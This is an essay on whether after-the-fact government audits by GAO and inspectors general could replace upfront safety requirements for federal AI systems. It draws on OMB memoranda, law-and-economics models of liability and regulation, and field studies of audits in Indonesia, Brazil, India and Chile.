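# Can After-the-Fact Government Audits Replace Upfront AI Safety Requirements?

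## What do government auditors do, and what would it mean for them to replace upfront rules?

Federal agencies in the United States run thousands of AI systems. The highest-stakes ones help diagnose patients, identify criminal suspects, screen asylum seekers and flag benefit claims that look fraudulent. Two kinds of control exist to keep such systems safe. Upfront requirements are duties that an agency must meet before it deploys a system or to keep using it, such as testing it or assessing its likely effects in writing. After-the-fact audits are independent reviews of a system or programme that an agency has already chosen or begun to run, and they end in a published report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the whole government. Inspectors general (IGs) each have an office inside an agency and audit that agency.

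Upfront requirements take money and staff time, and since 2025 the White House has pressed agencies to drop procedures that slow AI adoption. Auditors can already examine almost any federal programme. Could the government drop the upfront requirements and let auditors find what goes wrong? The answer depends partly on what auditors have the power to do and partly on what "replace" means.

### The auditors

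Congress created GAO in 1921. It belongs to the legislative branch, so the president does not direct its work. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, 96 percent of the resources GAO spent on its reviews in fiscal 2025 went to work that Congress had requested or required by law. The other 4 percent went to work initiated by GAO's head, the Comptroller General. GAO therefore audits an AI system mostly because someone in Congress has worried about it, and it is unlikely to audit a system that no committee has heard of.

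The Congressional Research Service primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general (IGs) whose positions are established by law, 63 of them under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The president nominates half of the 70, subject to Senate confirmation, and agency heads appoint the rest. An IG reports to both the agency head and Congress. The agency head may not block an audit except, in some cases, on national security grounds. IGs conduct some reviews because of a statute or a request, and start others in response to a complaint or concern.

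Most IGs can examine only one agency. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors general who could follow a problem across departments, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none operates today. If several departments bought the same flawed AI tool, GAO would be the only permanent auditor that could examine them all.

### From request to follow-up

Government auditors do several kinds of work, but performance audits are the kind that would have to replace upfront requirements. In a performance audit, the auditor examines whether a programme gets results, whether the agency has it under control, or whether it complies with law and policy. Auditors may also analyse what could happen to the programme in future. The auditor compares practice with criteria (laws, rules, policies or benchmarks) and records a finding where practice falls short.

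Inspections are usually narrower than audits and follow lighter standards of evidence, while investigations concern misconduct by individuals. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with waiting times for veterans' health care. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs audited waiting times at several facilities across one region, inspected access to care at a single facility in Alaska, and investigated allegations that employees at a medical centre in North Carolina had manipulated the figures.

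GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2019) describes how an audit runs. GAO first sends the agency a letter that names the subject, the source of the request and the questions to be answered. The agency should arrange an entrance conference within 14 days, where the two sides agree on contacts, sites and data. During fieldwork, auditors read records, interview staff, observe operations and run their own analyses. GAO then checks its facts with the responsible officials at an exit conference and sends them a draft, on which they usually have 7 to 30 days to comment. GAO typically prints their written comments in the final report and states where it disagrees. The members of Congress who requested the work may delay the report's release by up to 30 days.

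By law, the agency must then tell Congress and GAO in writing, within 180 days (Congress raised the limit from 60), what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. GAO lists each recommendation as open in a public database until it judges that the agency has carried it out or met its intent, or that events have made it irrelevant. IGs follow a similar process. They must post an audit on their website within three days of giving the final version to the agency head, and their half-yearly reports to Congress list outstanding recommendations.

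GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) catalogued the AI requirements that apply across government and the bodies that oversee them. The review took from November 2024 to September 2025, even though it consisted largely of reading documents and interviewing officials, with no system to test. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), declined to meet the auditors. The first sent written feedback instead. OMB did not respond when GAO asked for comments on the draft, and GAO published the report without them.

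### What auditors can and cannot compel

Auditors' strongest power is access to records. GAO can demand an agency's internal memoranda, drafts and classified files. In certain circumstances it can also get records from private contractors, which matters when a vendor built the AI system. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the agency head, who has 20 days to produce it or explain. GAO can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days, and sue. A court can order the agency to hand over the record and punish defiance as contempt. The president or the director of OMB can bar the lawsuit, but only by certifying that the record belongs to certain protected categories and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

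Inspectors general (IGs) have direct access to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents and question people under oath. Most IGs must also report any "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the agency head at once, and the agency head must pass the report unaltered to Congress within seven days.

GAO and IGs can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to switch a system off, retrain a model or compensate the people it harmed, and they cannot fine anyone. An investigation of an individual may lead to prosecution, dismissal or a ban from federal contracts, but a performance audit leads only to recommendations. Any pressure to follow them comes from Congress, which controls agencies' funding. An agency must send its response to GAO's recommendations to the appropriations committees with its next budget request.

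This limit is deliberate. A House committee's inquiry led to an early inspector general post at the health and welfare department in 1976. The committee wanted an official with "no program operating responsibilities". An auditor who could turn systems off would be partly running them, and would eventually have to audit his own decisions.

### The upfront requirements for federal AI

GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025. Many concern research, training, purchasing or committees. Agencies' two most important duties for the safety of AI in use are to list their AI uses and to put safeguards around the risky ones.

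Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, first required federal agencies to list their AI uses. Two years later Congress wrote the requirement into law in section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act. Each agency must compile an inventory of its AI use cases at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

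The safeguards have a weaker legal basis. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum of guidance, but according to GAO's summary, that guidance only has to inform agencies' policies, recommend ways around barriers to AI, and identify best practices against discrimination. This leaves the White House wide discretion over which safeguards to include, and two administrations have used that discretion differently. The Biden administration issued OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, in March 2024. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which is still in effect.

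M-25-21 applies its safeguards only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or access to jobs, housing and government services. Having a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a use. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding eligibility for benefits. But the safeguards do not apply if officials conclude that the output is only one input to a decision based mainly on something else.

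Where these rules apply, agencies must follow seven minimum risk management practices. Before deployment, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions, if necessary by querying a vendor's product from the outside, and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and comments on it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and keep it under suitable human oversight. It must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

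Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were doing all this. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The deadline covered systems already running when OMB issued the memorandum, so their "pre-deployment" tests could come long after deployment.

The agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the required practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the officer certifies them, though they must still apply the practices where practicable.

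The two memoranda share a core but differ in what they give the people on the receiving end:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year from OMB | 3 April 2026 |
| Uses that miss it | Stop until compliant | Safely discontinue |
| Who can rebut the presumption for a listed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing |
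| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

### Who enforces the requirements

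An OMB memorandum binds agencies roughly as a head office's instructions bind its branches. OMB, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, addresses its instructions to the heads of agencies. It notes that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a person wronged by an untested system generally cannot sue over the missing test, though some other law may help.

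Enforcement falls first to the agency's chief AI officer, who oversees compliance. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and OMB can request its documentation, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for leaving a non-compliant system running. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. A Senate committee objected to a similar arrangement in 1978. It backed the Inspector General Act because it saw an "inherent conflict of interest" when auditors worked under the person whose programmes they audited.

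The current upfront requirements have no independent enforcer, and auditors partly fill that gap. GAO reports that in December 2023 it checked agencies against the AI requirements then in force and made 35 recommendations to 19 of them, including OMB. That was an after-the-fact audit that used upfront requirements as its criteria. Replacing the requirements with audits would remove those criteria and leave auditors to do the work of both.

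### Three meanings of "substitute"

Suppose an agency wants a model that scans benefit claims for fraud, but the model wrongly flags honest people who have recently changed address. A pre-launch test on old claims could reveal this error before anyone loses a payment. An audit might replace that test in three senses.

One meaning of "replace" is that audits catch the same failures that upfront rules would. To do this, an auditor would have to know that a model exists, choose to examine it, and have both the data on its error rate and a standard for judging whether that rate is a failure. Under this meaning, an audit that exposes a fault three years after launch still counts as a success.

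Another is deterrence. If officials expect an audit and fear the result, they may test the model without being told to, even if no audit ever happens. Auditing a small share of systems could then protect people from the rest as well. But auditors cannot fine anyone, so officials would have to fear bad publicity, hostile questions in Congress or trouble with their budget.

The third meaning, timely correction, matters most to the claimants. It means that the audit leads the agency to fix the model before it has done much harm. An audit as long as GAO's ten-month review of AI policy, followed by the 180 days that an agency has to answer recommendations, would put up to sixteen months between the start of the audit and the agency's formal reply. The total delay also includes the time the model ran before anyone asked for an audit and the time the repair takes. The model goes on stopping payments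 until the agency acts. The agency can act before it formally replies, once auditors raise the problem during fieldwork or at the exit conference. If an IG considers the problem flagrant, the IG can bring it before Congress within about a week of reporting it to the agency head.

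## When can checking afterwards do the work of rules set in advance?

Economists have studied a similar choice in the law of accidents since the 1970s. A factory that might poison its neighbours can face safety regulation, which sets the precautions it must take before it opens, or liability, which makes it pay for the harm if the neighbours sue. A factory that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them. In much the same way, an audit deters officials from skipping a safeguard if they expect it to expose the omission. Audits would therefore probably fail under the same conditions as liability.

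### Liability and regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether the regulator or the injurer knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. The mathematics is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

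In the model, each party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h, and h differs from party to party. Society does best if each party minimises

x + p(x)h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party should keep spending until the next dollar of care would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. More dangerous parties should therefore spend more.

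Under liability, a party minimises its own costs instead. If q is the chance that a victim sues and y is the value of the party's assets, these come to

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

If victims always sue and the party can always pay, the party's total cost equals society's, and the party takes the right amount of care without a regulator. If victims sometimes fail to sue, or the harm exceeds the party's assets, the party takes too little care. A firm worth $1 million has no more reason to prevent a $50 million disaster than a $1 million one.

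Regulation avoids both problems, because a party must meet the standard before it may operate. Its weakness is that the regulator knows how harm varies across the population but not how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe parties then have to spend too much on care, and dangerous ones may spend too little.

Shavell works through an example in which an accident might cost any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, all equally likely. The best single standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than that standard if parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, or have assets of $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance. The standard does better if they have assets of $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance.

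Using both liability and regulation is often better than using either alone. Liability pushes the more dangerous parties beyond the minimum, so the regulator can set the minimum lower, at $70 in the first case and $76 in the second. In the third case, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to push anyone past $86.12, so adding liability to regulation has no benefit.

Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something the parties do not, such as how toxic a chemical is. Regulation then helps most when the parties underestimate the danger. If they overestimate it enough, they already take plenty of care, so a standard is useless.

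The model leaves out the cost of administering liability and regulation, which Shavell thought was a point in liability's favour. Courts spend nothing on a factory that never hurts anyone, whereas regulation costs money at every factory. Audits are attractive for federal AI for the same reason. Many of the government's AI systems may never do serious harm, and audits would take up time only at the agencies being examined.

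### From factories to agencies

To apply the model to audits, let q be the chance that an auditor finds the missing safeguard, and let y be the most the finding could cost the agency. A federal department has far more money than most factories, but auditors cannot fine it, so little of that money is at stake. If q and y are both low, regulation alone does best in the model, and the threat of later consequences adds nothing.

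That answer assumes someone enforces the regulation. In Shavell's model, parties cannot operate until they comply, whereas an agency that ignores M-25-21 faces no set penalty for leaving its system running. Shavell notes that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. But if nobody enforces a rule, it deters no better than liability does when nobody sues. The model therefore supports upfront requirements only to the extent that someone can stop a launch.

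An agency's staff usually know the programme and its data better than OMB does, though for a purchased system the vendor may know more than either. A uniform rule such as "every model must be 95 percent accurate" would be too strict for sorting mail and too lax for diagnosing cancer. M-25-21 avoids much of this problem because it requires agencies to test but does not set a passing score. OMB may know things that a single agency does not, such as how similar tools have failed elsewhere. In Shavell's extended model, this makes a minimum standard more useful.

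Audits have one advantage over lawsuits: an auditor can look for a missing test before the model has hurt anyone, while courts generally act only after someone has been harmed. Audits done that early are closer to inspections than to liability.

### When nobody knows how much care is enough

A firm that can pay for the harm it causes and is certain to be sued may still take too little care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies negligence, under which a firm pays only if its care fell below the level that a court later considers adequate. The firm has to choose its precautions before it knows that level.

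In the 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues write the firm's expected cost as

C(x) + A(x)R(x).

Here C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, and R(x) is the probability that the court will demand more care than the firm took. Extra care saves the firm money by making accidents rarer and by making the firm less likely to lose in court if one happens.

How much care firms take depends on how uncertain the legal standard is. If firms know the standard fairly well, a little extra care makes them almost safe from liability, so they take more care than is ideal. If it is very uncertain, the same extra care gives them little protection in court, and they take too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of a well-understood risk.

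A minimum safety rule corrects the shortfall by raising the least care a firm may take, and the firm also learns that no court will set a lower standard. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability still leads firms to take more care than the minimum. Where firms already take too much care, adding a minimum makes matters worse. A comment on the original article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), showed that the proof needs one more mild assumption.

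Federal AI looks more like genetic engineering in the 1980s than like driving, because an official deciding how thoroughly to test a fraud model cannot easily predict what an auditor will consider adequate three years later. On this theory, the government should combine audits with a modest set of upfront requirements. How modest those requirements can be depends on the audits. In the model, the required minimum can be below the ideal only because the firm might be held liable. If there is no chance of a judgment against the firm, the minimum should rise to the ideal level. An administration that relaxes its upfront rules because auditors will catch the problems would therefore first have to strengthen the consequences of being caught.

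### A worked example

Suppose an agency is about to launch a model that decides which benefit payments to stop. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A safeguard would cost the agency $1 million and avert $5 million of expected harm to the public, for a net gain to society of $4 million. No rule requires the safeguard. An audit would have a 20% chance of detecting that the safeguard was missing, and detection would cost the agency $0.5 million in embarrassment and repairs.

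An agency that counts only its own costs skips the safeguard, because the safeguard costs $1 million now and the expected penalty is 0.2 × $0.5 million, or $0.1 million.

That decision will change only if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds $1 million. If the probability stays at 0.2, the penalty has to exceed $5 million, ten times its present size. If the penalty stays at $0.5 million, Congress cannot change the decision by hiring more auditors, because even certain detection would cost the agency only half as much as the safeguard. Raising both works better, because at a detection rate of 0.5, any penalty above $2 million is enough.

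Most officials also care about the public, at least somewhat. Suppose an official counts each dollar of public harm as if it cost the agency w dollars. Without an audit, she buys the safeguard if 5w is greater than 1, which means w is above 0.20. The prospect of an audit adds $0.1 million to the cost of skipping the safeguard, which lowers the threshold to 0.18. The audit therefore changes the decision only for officials who value a dollar of public harm between 18 and 20 cents. Officials who care more would have bought the safeguard anyway, and those who care less still skip it.

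If an upfront requirement blocks the launch until it is met, the agency must weigh the $1 million against the whole value of using the model, and it will pay if the model is worth more. If the requirement isn't enforced, the agency again has to guess whether an auditor will notice, although ignoring a written rule may embarrass it more than skipping a precaution that no rule required.

The audit might still help by leading the agency to correct the model. Suppose the harm builds up at $1 million a year for five years. If the audit detects the problem, it does so at the end of the third year, and the agency repairs the model at once. What this saves depends on whether anyone can undo the harm:

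| Kind of harm | Saved if the audit detects the problem | Expected saving at a detection rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as withheld money that the agency repays in full | $5 million | $1 million |
| Irreversible and spread over five years, such as evictions after payments stop | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Irreversible and all at the start, such as a fatal error soon after launch | $0 | $0 |

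The safeguard averts $5 million of harm in every row. When harm is irreversible, the penalty needed to deter the agency stays the same, but failing to deter it does much more damage because later correction cannot undo the harm. In the last row, even a perfect auditor who arrives after three years prevents none of the harm.

The economics paper *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* similarly finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when victims receive only partial compensation, as after a death or serious injury, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. The paper concerns victims who can affect their own exposure to the risk, but people who depend on a federal benefit often cannot, because they have no other agency to apply to.

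### Police patrols and fire alarms

The detection rate of 0.2 was an arbitrary assumption. The real rate depends on how auditors learn where to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. With a "fire alarm", Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies on its behalf. Fire alarms take less work for Congress, so a Congress that rarely patrols is not necessarily neglecting oversight.

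Government auditors both respond to complaints and look for problems themselves. GAO mostly waits until a complaint reaches Congress and then looks for problems systematically, while inspectors general can respond to complaints or start looking on their own initiative.

Audits prompted by complaints work if the people harmed can tell that something is wrong. A claimant will notice that her payment has stopped, but she may not know that a model flagged her, and she cannot see that it also flagged thousands of honest people who had recently moved house. A patient whose scan an AI system misreads may never suspect anything. To find such errors, auditors must either check systems routinely or wait for an insider to report them.

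Many of the warnings that auditors rely on come from upfront requirements. Journalists and advocacy groups learn which systems exist from a public inventory, and an appeal process produces a record of complaints. Notices that AI had contributed to an adverse decision were another source of warnings, but M-25-21 no longer lists them among its minimum practices. If the government abolished the remaining requirements and relied on audits, auditors would receive fewer warnings even though they would need more.

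### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

Deterrence is hard to measure from ordinary audits because auditors tend to go where they expect trouble. Some governments have assigned audits by lottery or formula, so researchers can compare similar places that faced different risks of an audit. Most of this evidence concerns corruption or public spending in other countries, and none concerns AI.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A project normally had a 4 percent chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages, and officials there were told before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their projects.

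Measuring the theft took a lot of work. Engineers took ten core samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears in honest construction. Across all the villages, about 24 percent of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, and Olken calculated that this more than justified the cost of the audits.

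The engineers finished their measurements before the final round of audits. Until then, auditors had visited only one village in each selected area, to prove that the threat of an audit was real. Most of the improvement therefore came from officials expecting an audit, and very little from auditors finding and correcting problems.

The audits applied a simple standard, which required a village to account for every rupiah. The penalties were mostly social. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, officials who had stolen money might have to return it in public, and the village risked losing future grants. Prosecution was possible but rare. This is encouraging for GAO, which also relies on publicity. But a village official has to face the neighbours he cheated when building their road, while the manager of a federal fraud model is unlikely to meet the people it flags.

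Olken also tested guaranteed audits, which no US auditor could promise for thousands of AI systems. We can't tell from the experiment what would happen if the chance of an audit rose from 4 percent to 20 percent. Even with guaranteed audits, almost 20 percent of the spending was unaccounted for, perhaps because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom had proof of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that they replaced one kind of corruption with another.

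Olken's team also tried the equivalent of a fire alarm in some of the same villages, distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, some with an anonymous comment form attached. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither measure had a statistically significant effect on missing money overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three-quarters of the spending. Similarly, many people affected by a federal AI system will defend their own claim, but few have the means or the motive to investigate the system's error rate.

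### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's federal government ran a larger programme, in which it chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal funds. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the main study of the programme's effects covers 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the lottery could pick the same municipality more than once, the researchers could compare municipalities that had already been audited with others that had not.

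*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. This is 8 percent of existing corruption, so the effect is much smaller than the eight percentage points in Indonesia. A past audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 percent. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' behaviour to separate the possible reasons for the decline in corruption. They attribute most of it to politicians' belief that corruption had become more likely to bring penalties other than lost votes.

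The auditors thus had a legal standard (the rules on federal money) and courts that could enforce it. US inspectors general can refer suspected crimes for prosecution, so the Brazilian result may also apply to an official who takes a bribe from an AI vendor. It is weaker evidence about an official who launches a model without testing it properly, since poor testing is usually not a crime.

The same audits seem to have had an even weaker effect on career officials. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found only one short-run improvement among municipal bureaucrats, in management practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. Ferrali and Kim call this surprising, because the audits did help to remove corrupt politicians and the law allowed severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats. Since career staff run most federal AI systems,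 this result is probably a better guide than the one for mayors.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to undergo environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the audit market to give auditors an incentive to report accurately.

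Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. With the new incentives, auditors reported more truthfully and far fewer plants received false certificates of compliance. The plants then cut their pollution.

The plants were already subject to the limits and the regulator before the experiment, but the regulator now began to receive accurate information. The experiment is therefore evidence that good audits make upfront standards work better, but it can't show whether audits would have worked without any standards. Auditors can also measure a chimney's emissions against a numerical limit more easily than they can decide whether a hiring tool is fair.

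GAO does not depend on fees from the agencies it audits, so it does not have the Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest. That problem is more relevant to the private firms that might share the work. If an AI vendor chose and paid the firm that certified its product, an agency relying on the certificate could easily see every model reported as just inside the acceptable range. M-25-21 reduces this risk only partly, because the person who reviews an impact assessment still works for the agency that wants to use the system.

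### Officials who avoid the paperwork in Chile

Audits can also push officials in the wrong direction. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied public purchasing in Chile, where officials often had some choice over whether to hold an auction or give a contract directly to a supplier. The purchasing rules favoured auctions, which are more open and competitive.

Gerardino and colleagues used the way Chile's auditors selected public bodies in 2011 and 2012 to estimate how audits affected purchasing. Among medium-risk bodies, an importance score helped determine which ones were audited. Bodies just above and just below the cut-off score were otherwise similar, so a sudden difference in purchasing at that point was probably an effect of the audits.

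The audits led officials to hold fewer auctions. Competition among suppliers fell, and more contracts went to small, local firms and to existing suppliers. This happened because an auction has more steps for auditors to check than a direct contract. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. The working-paper version of *Distortion by Audit* reports that procurement officers regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe. They could protect themselves by choosing direct contracts. The researchers wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that this shift went against the goals of the regulation the audits were meant to enforce.

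Chile's audits clearly changed behaviour because officials feared them. Judging by the worked example, Congress would have to strengthen the penalties behind US audits, and doing so would increase the risk of the same distortion.

An agency's decision about how to classify an AI model closely parallels the choice between auctions and direct contracts. If the agency classifies the model as high-impact, it must follow all the minimum practices, and an auditor can find fault with each one. It avoids them all if it decides the model is only one input to a human decision. Auditors who mostly inspected the paperwork of high-impact systems would find the most faults at the agencies that had classified their systems honestly, and other agencies would learn to keep their models out of the category. Abolishing the minimum practices would remove that temptation, but it would also remove the tests. Auditors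 could instead choose which systems to audit by how much harm they might do, and examine the decision to leave a model out of the high-impact category as closely as the tests of a model inside it.

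## Can an auditor find a failure when no rule says what correct looks like?

The audits in Indonesia, Gujarat and Chile all used a definite standard, such as Gujarat's limits on emissions. An auditor who examines a federal AI system may have nothing so definite. Suppose the model that scans benefit claims for fraud wrongly stops 3 of every 100 honest claims. The auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the result is a scandal or an improvement on the clerks who did the job before.

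### The four elements of a finding

US government auditors follow standards known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors find a problem, GAO expects them to establish four things, as far as the audit's purpose requires: the criteria (the required or desired state of affairs), the condition (the situation that exists), the cause of the difference between the two, and the actual or potential effect of that difference.

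Cause and effect both depend on the difference between condition and criteria, so an auditor who lacks criteria has trouble with three of the four elements. If a rule allowed the fraud model to stop at most 1 honest claim in 100, the auditor could ask why it stopped three (perhaps it treats a new address as suspicious) and work out how the extra stops harmed claimants. Without such a rule, the auditor can still report the 3 percent error rate. GAO allows auditors to report the condition alone when their task is only to establish a programme's current status. But auditors often base their recommendations on the cause, and an agency given only an error rate can reply that it already knew.

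Audit criteria must be "suitable", which GAO explains as relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, without leading the auditor to omit anything significant. Auditors may presume that criteria prescribed by law, regulation or policy are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, but they must be ready to defend criteria they choose themselves. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4043 Audit Criteria* requires auditors to consider whether they have suitable criteria before they take on an audit.

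Auditors can still use many kinds of criteria. GAO's examples include goals set by the agency's officials, technical standards, expert opinion, contracts, the programme's past performance and the performance of other organisations. An auditor can therefore reach a finding without an AI rule, but the agency may then dispute the criteria as well as the facts.

GAO counts 94 AI rules for federal agencies, but even M-25-21 sets no passing score for the tests it requires. An auditor can cite that memo if nobody tested the fraud model. If someone tested the model and accepted the 3 percent, the auditor needs another reason to call that figure too high.

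### Seventy-three AI uses without approval

Inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had clearer standards to check against. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published by the department's office of inspector general (OIG) in May 2026, covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory.

The inspectors worked under the standards for inspections, which are separate from the Yellow Book, but their main finding has all four elements. The criteria came from a departmental regulation that requires every IT system to have an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal approval in which a senior official accepts the security risk, before it runs. The condition was that 73 of the 82 uses went into operation without an ATO. The cause, according to the inspectors, was that the department put implementation ahead of cybersecurity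 and governance when it introduced AI. The effect was only potential, in that the systems might lack critical security controls, which could expose the department to data breaches or damage its reputation.

Each of the inspectors' findings rests on a rule, but only some of the rules are about AI:

| What the inspectors found | Rule behind the finding | If OMB withdrew M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| 73 of 82 AI uses had no ATO before operation | 2014 departmental regulation covering all IT systems | Finding stands |
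| Two of the nine uses with an ATO lacked required documents in the department's security database | The same regulation | Finding stands |
| Nobody could verify that the inventory was complete and accurate | Section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, and a 2019 departmental regulation on IT inventories | Finding stands |
| The department had not updated its IT policies for AI or written a policy on generative AI | M-25-21 | Finding loses its basis |
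| The department had not put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place | M-25-21 | Finding loses its basis |
| For eight sampled uses, the department had not performed or documented its reviews of whether they were high-impact | M-25-21 | Finding loses its basis |

The ATO finding is good evidence that auditors can detect failures without rules written specifically for AI. Even if OMB had never issued M-25-21, the inspectors could have reported that 73 AI uses had not gone through a required check. But the ATO is itself an upfront requirement, and it mainly covers security. A model that is safe from hackers can still stop the wrong person's payments.

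The findings that depend on M-25-21 most directly concern the people affected. The inspectors also needed the memorandum to choose their sample. They picked eight uses whose inventory descriptions appeared to meet the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI, then asked for proof that the department had made the same assessment. Without the definition, they could have said that these systems looked risky, but not that officials had failed to carry out a required review.

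The department met four of the seven M-25-21 requirements that the inspectors listed. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published an inventory. The inspectors counted the inventory requirement as met, but they couldn't verify the inventory because the department had compiled it solely from what the people in charge of each AI use reported once a year. An auditor who checked only whether the inventory existed would have missed that problem.

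The inspectors interviewed officials, compared policies with the rules and reviewed security controls. They did not measure how often a system got something wrong, so their findings don't show whether any of the 82 systems worked well. If the department had run the tests that M-25-21 requires, the inspectors would have had results to examine.

The inspection's fieldwork ran from July 2025 to March 2026. The department agreed with all four recommendations and promised a checklist for IT purchases by 30 June 2026, a department-wide regulation on impact assessments by 30 September, and revised policies and a new process for reviewing ATOs by 31 December. The last deadline is about a year and a half after the fieldwork began. None of the recommendations was to suspend the 73 uses in the meantime.

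USDA OIG concluded that fixing cybersecurity and privacy problems after a system is running is much harder and more expensive than dealing with them beforehand, and exposes the department to unnecessary risk. The inspectors did not estimate the extra cost, so this is their professional opinion, but they acted on it by using their after-the-fact review to recommend better upfront controls. They recommended a process to ensure that the department carries out a risk assessment, an ATO decision and an impact analysis before it allows AI onto its network.

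### Principles without requirements at the Defense Department

In May 2021 the Defense Department's deputy secretary set six tenets for "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. In October 2026 GAO reported on how the department was carrying out Responsible AI. Its auditors surveyed ten of the department's components, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI use.

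According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Oversight was further along on paper, since nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so.

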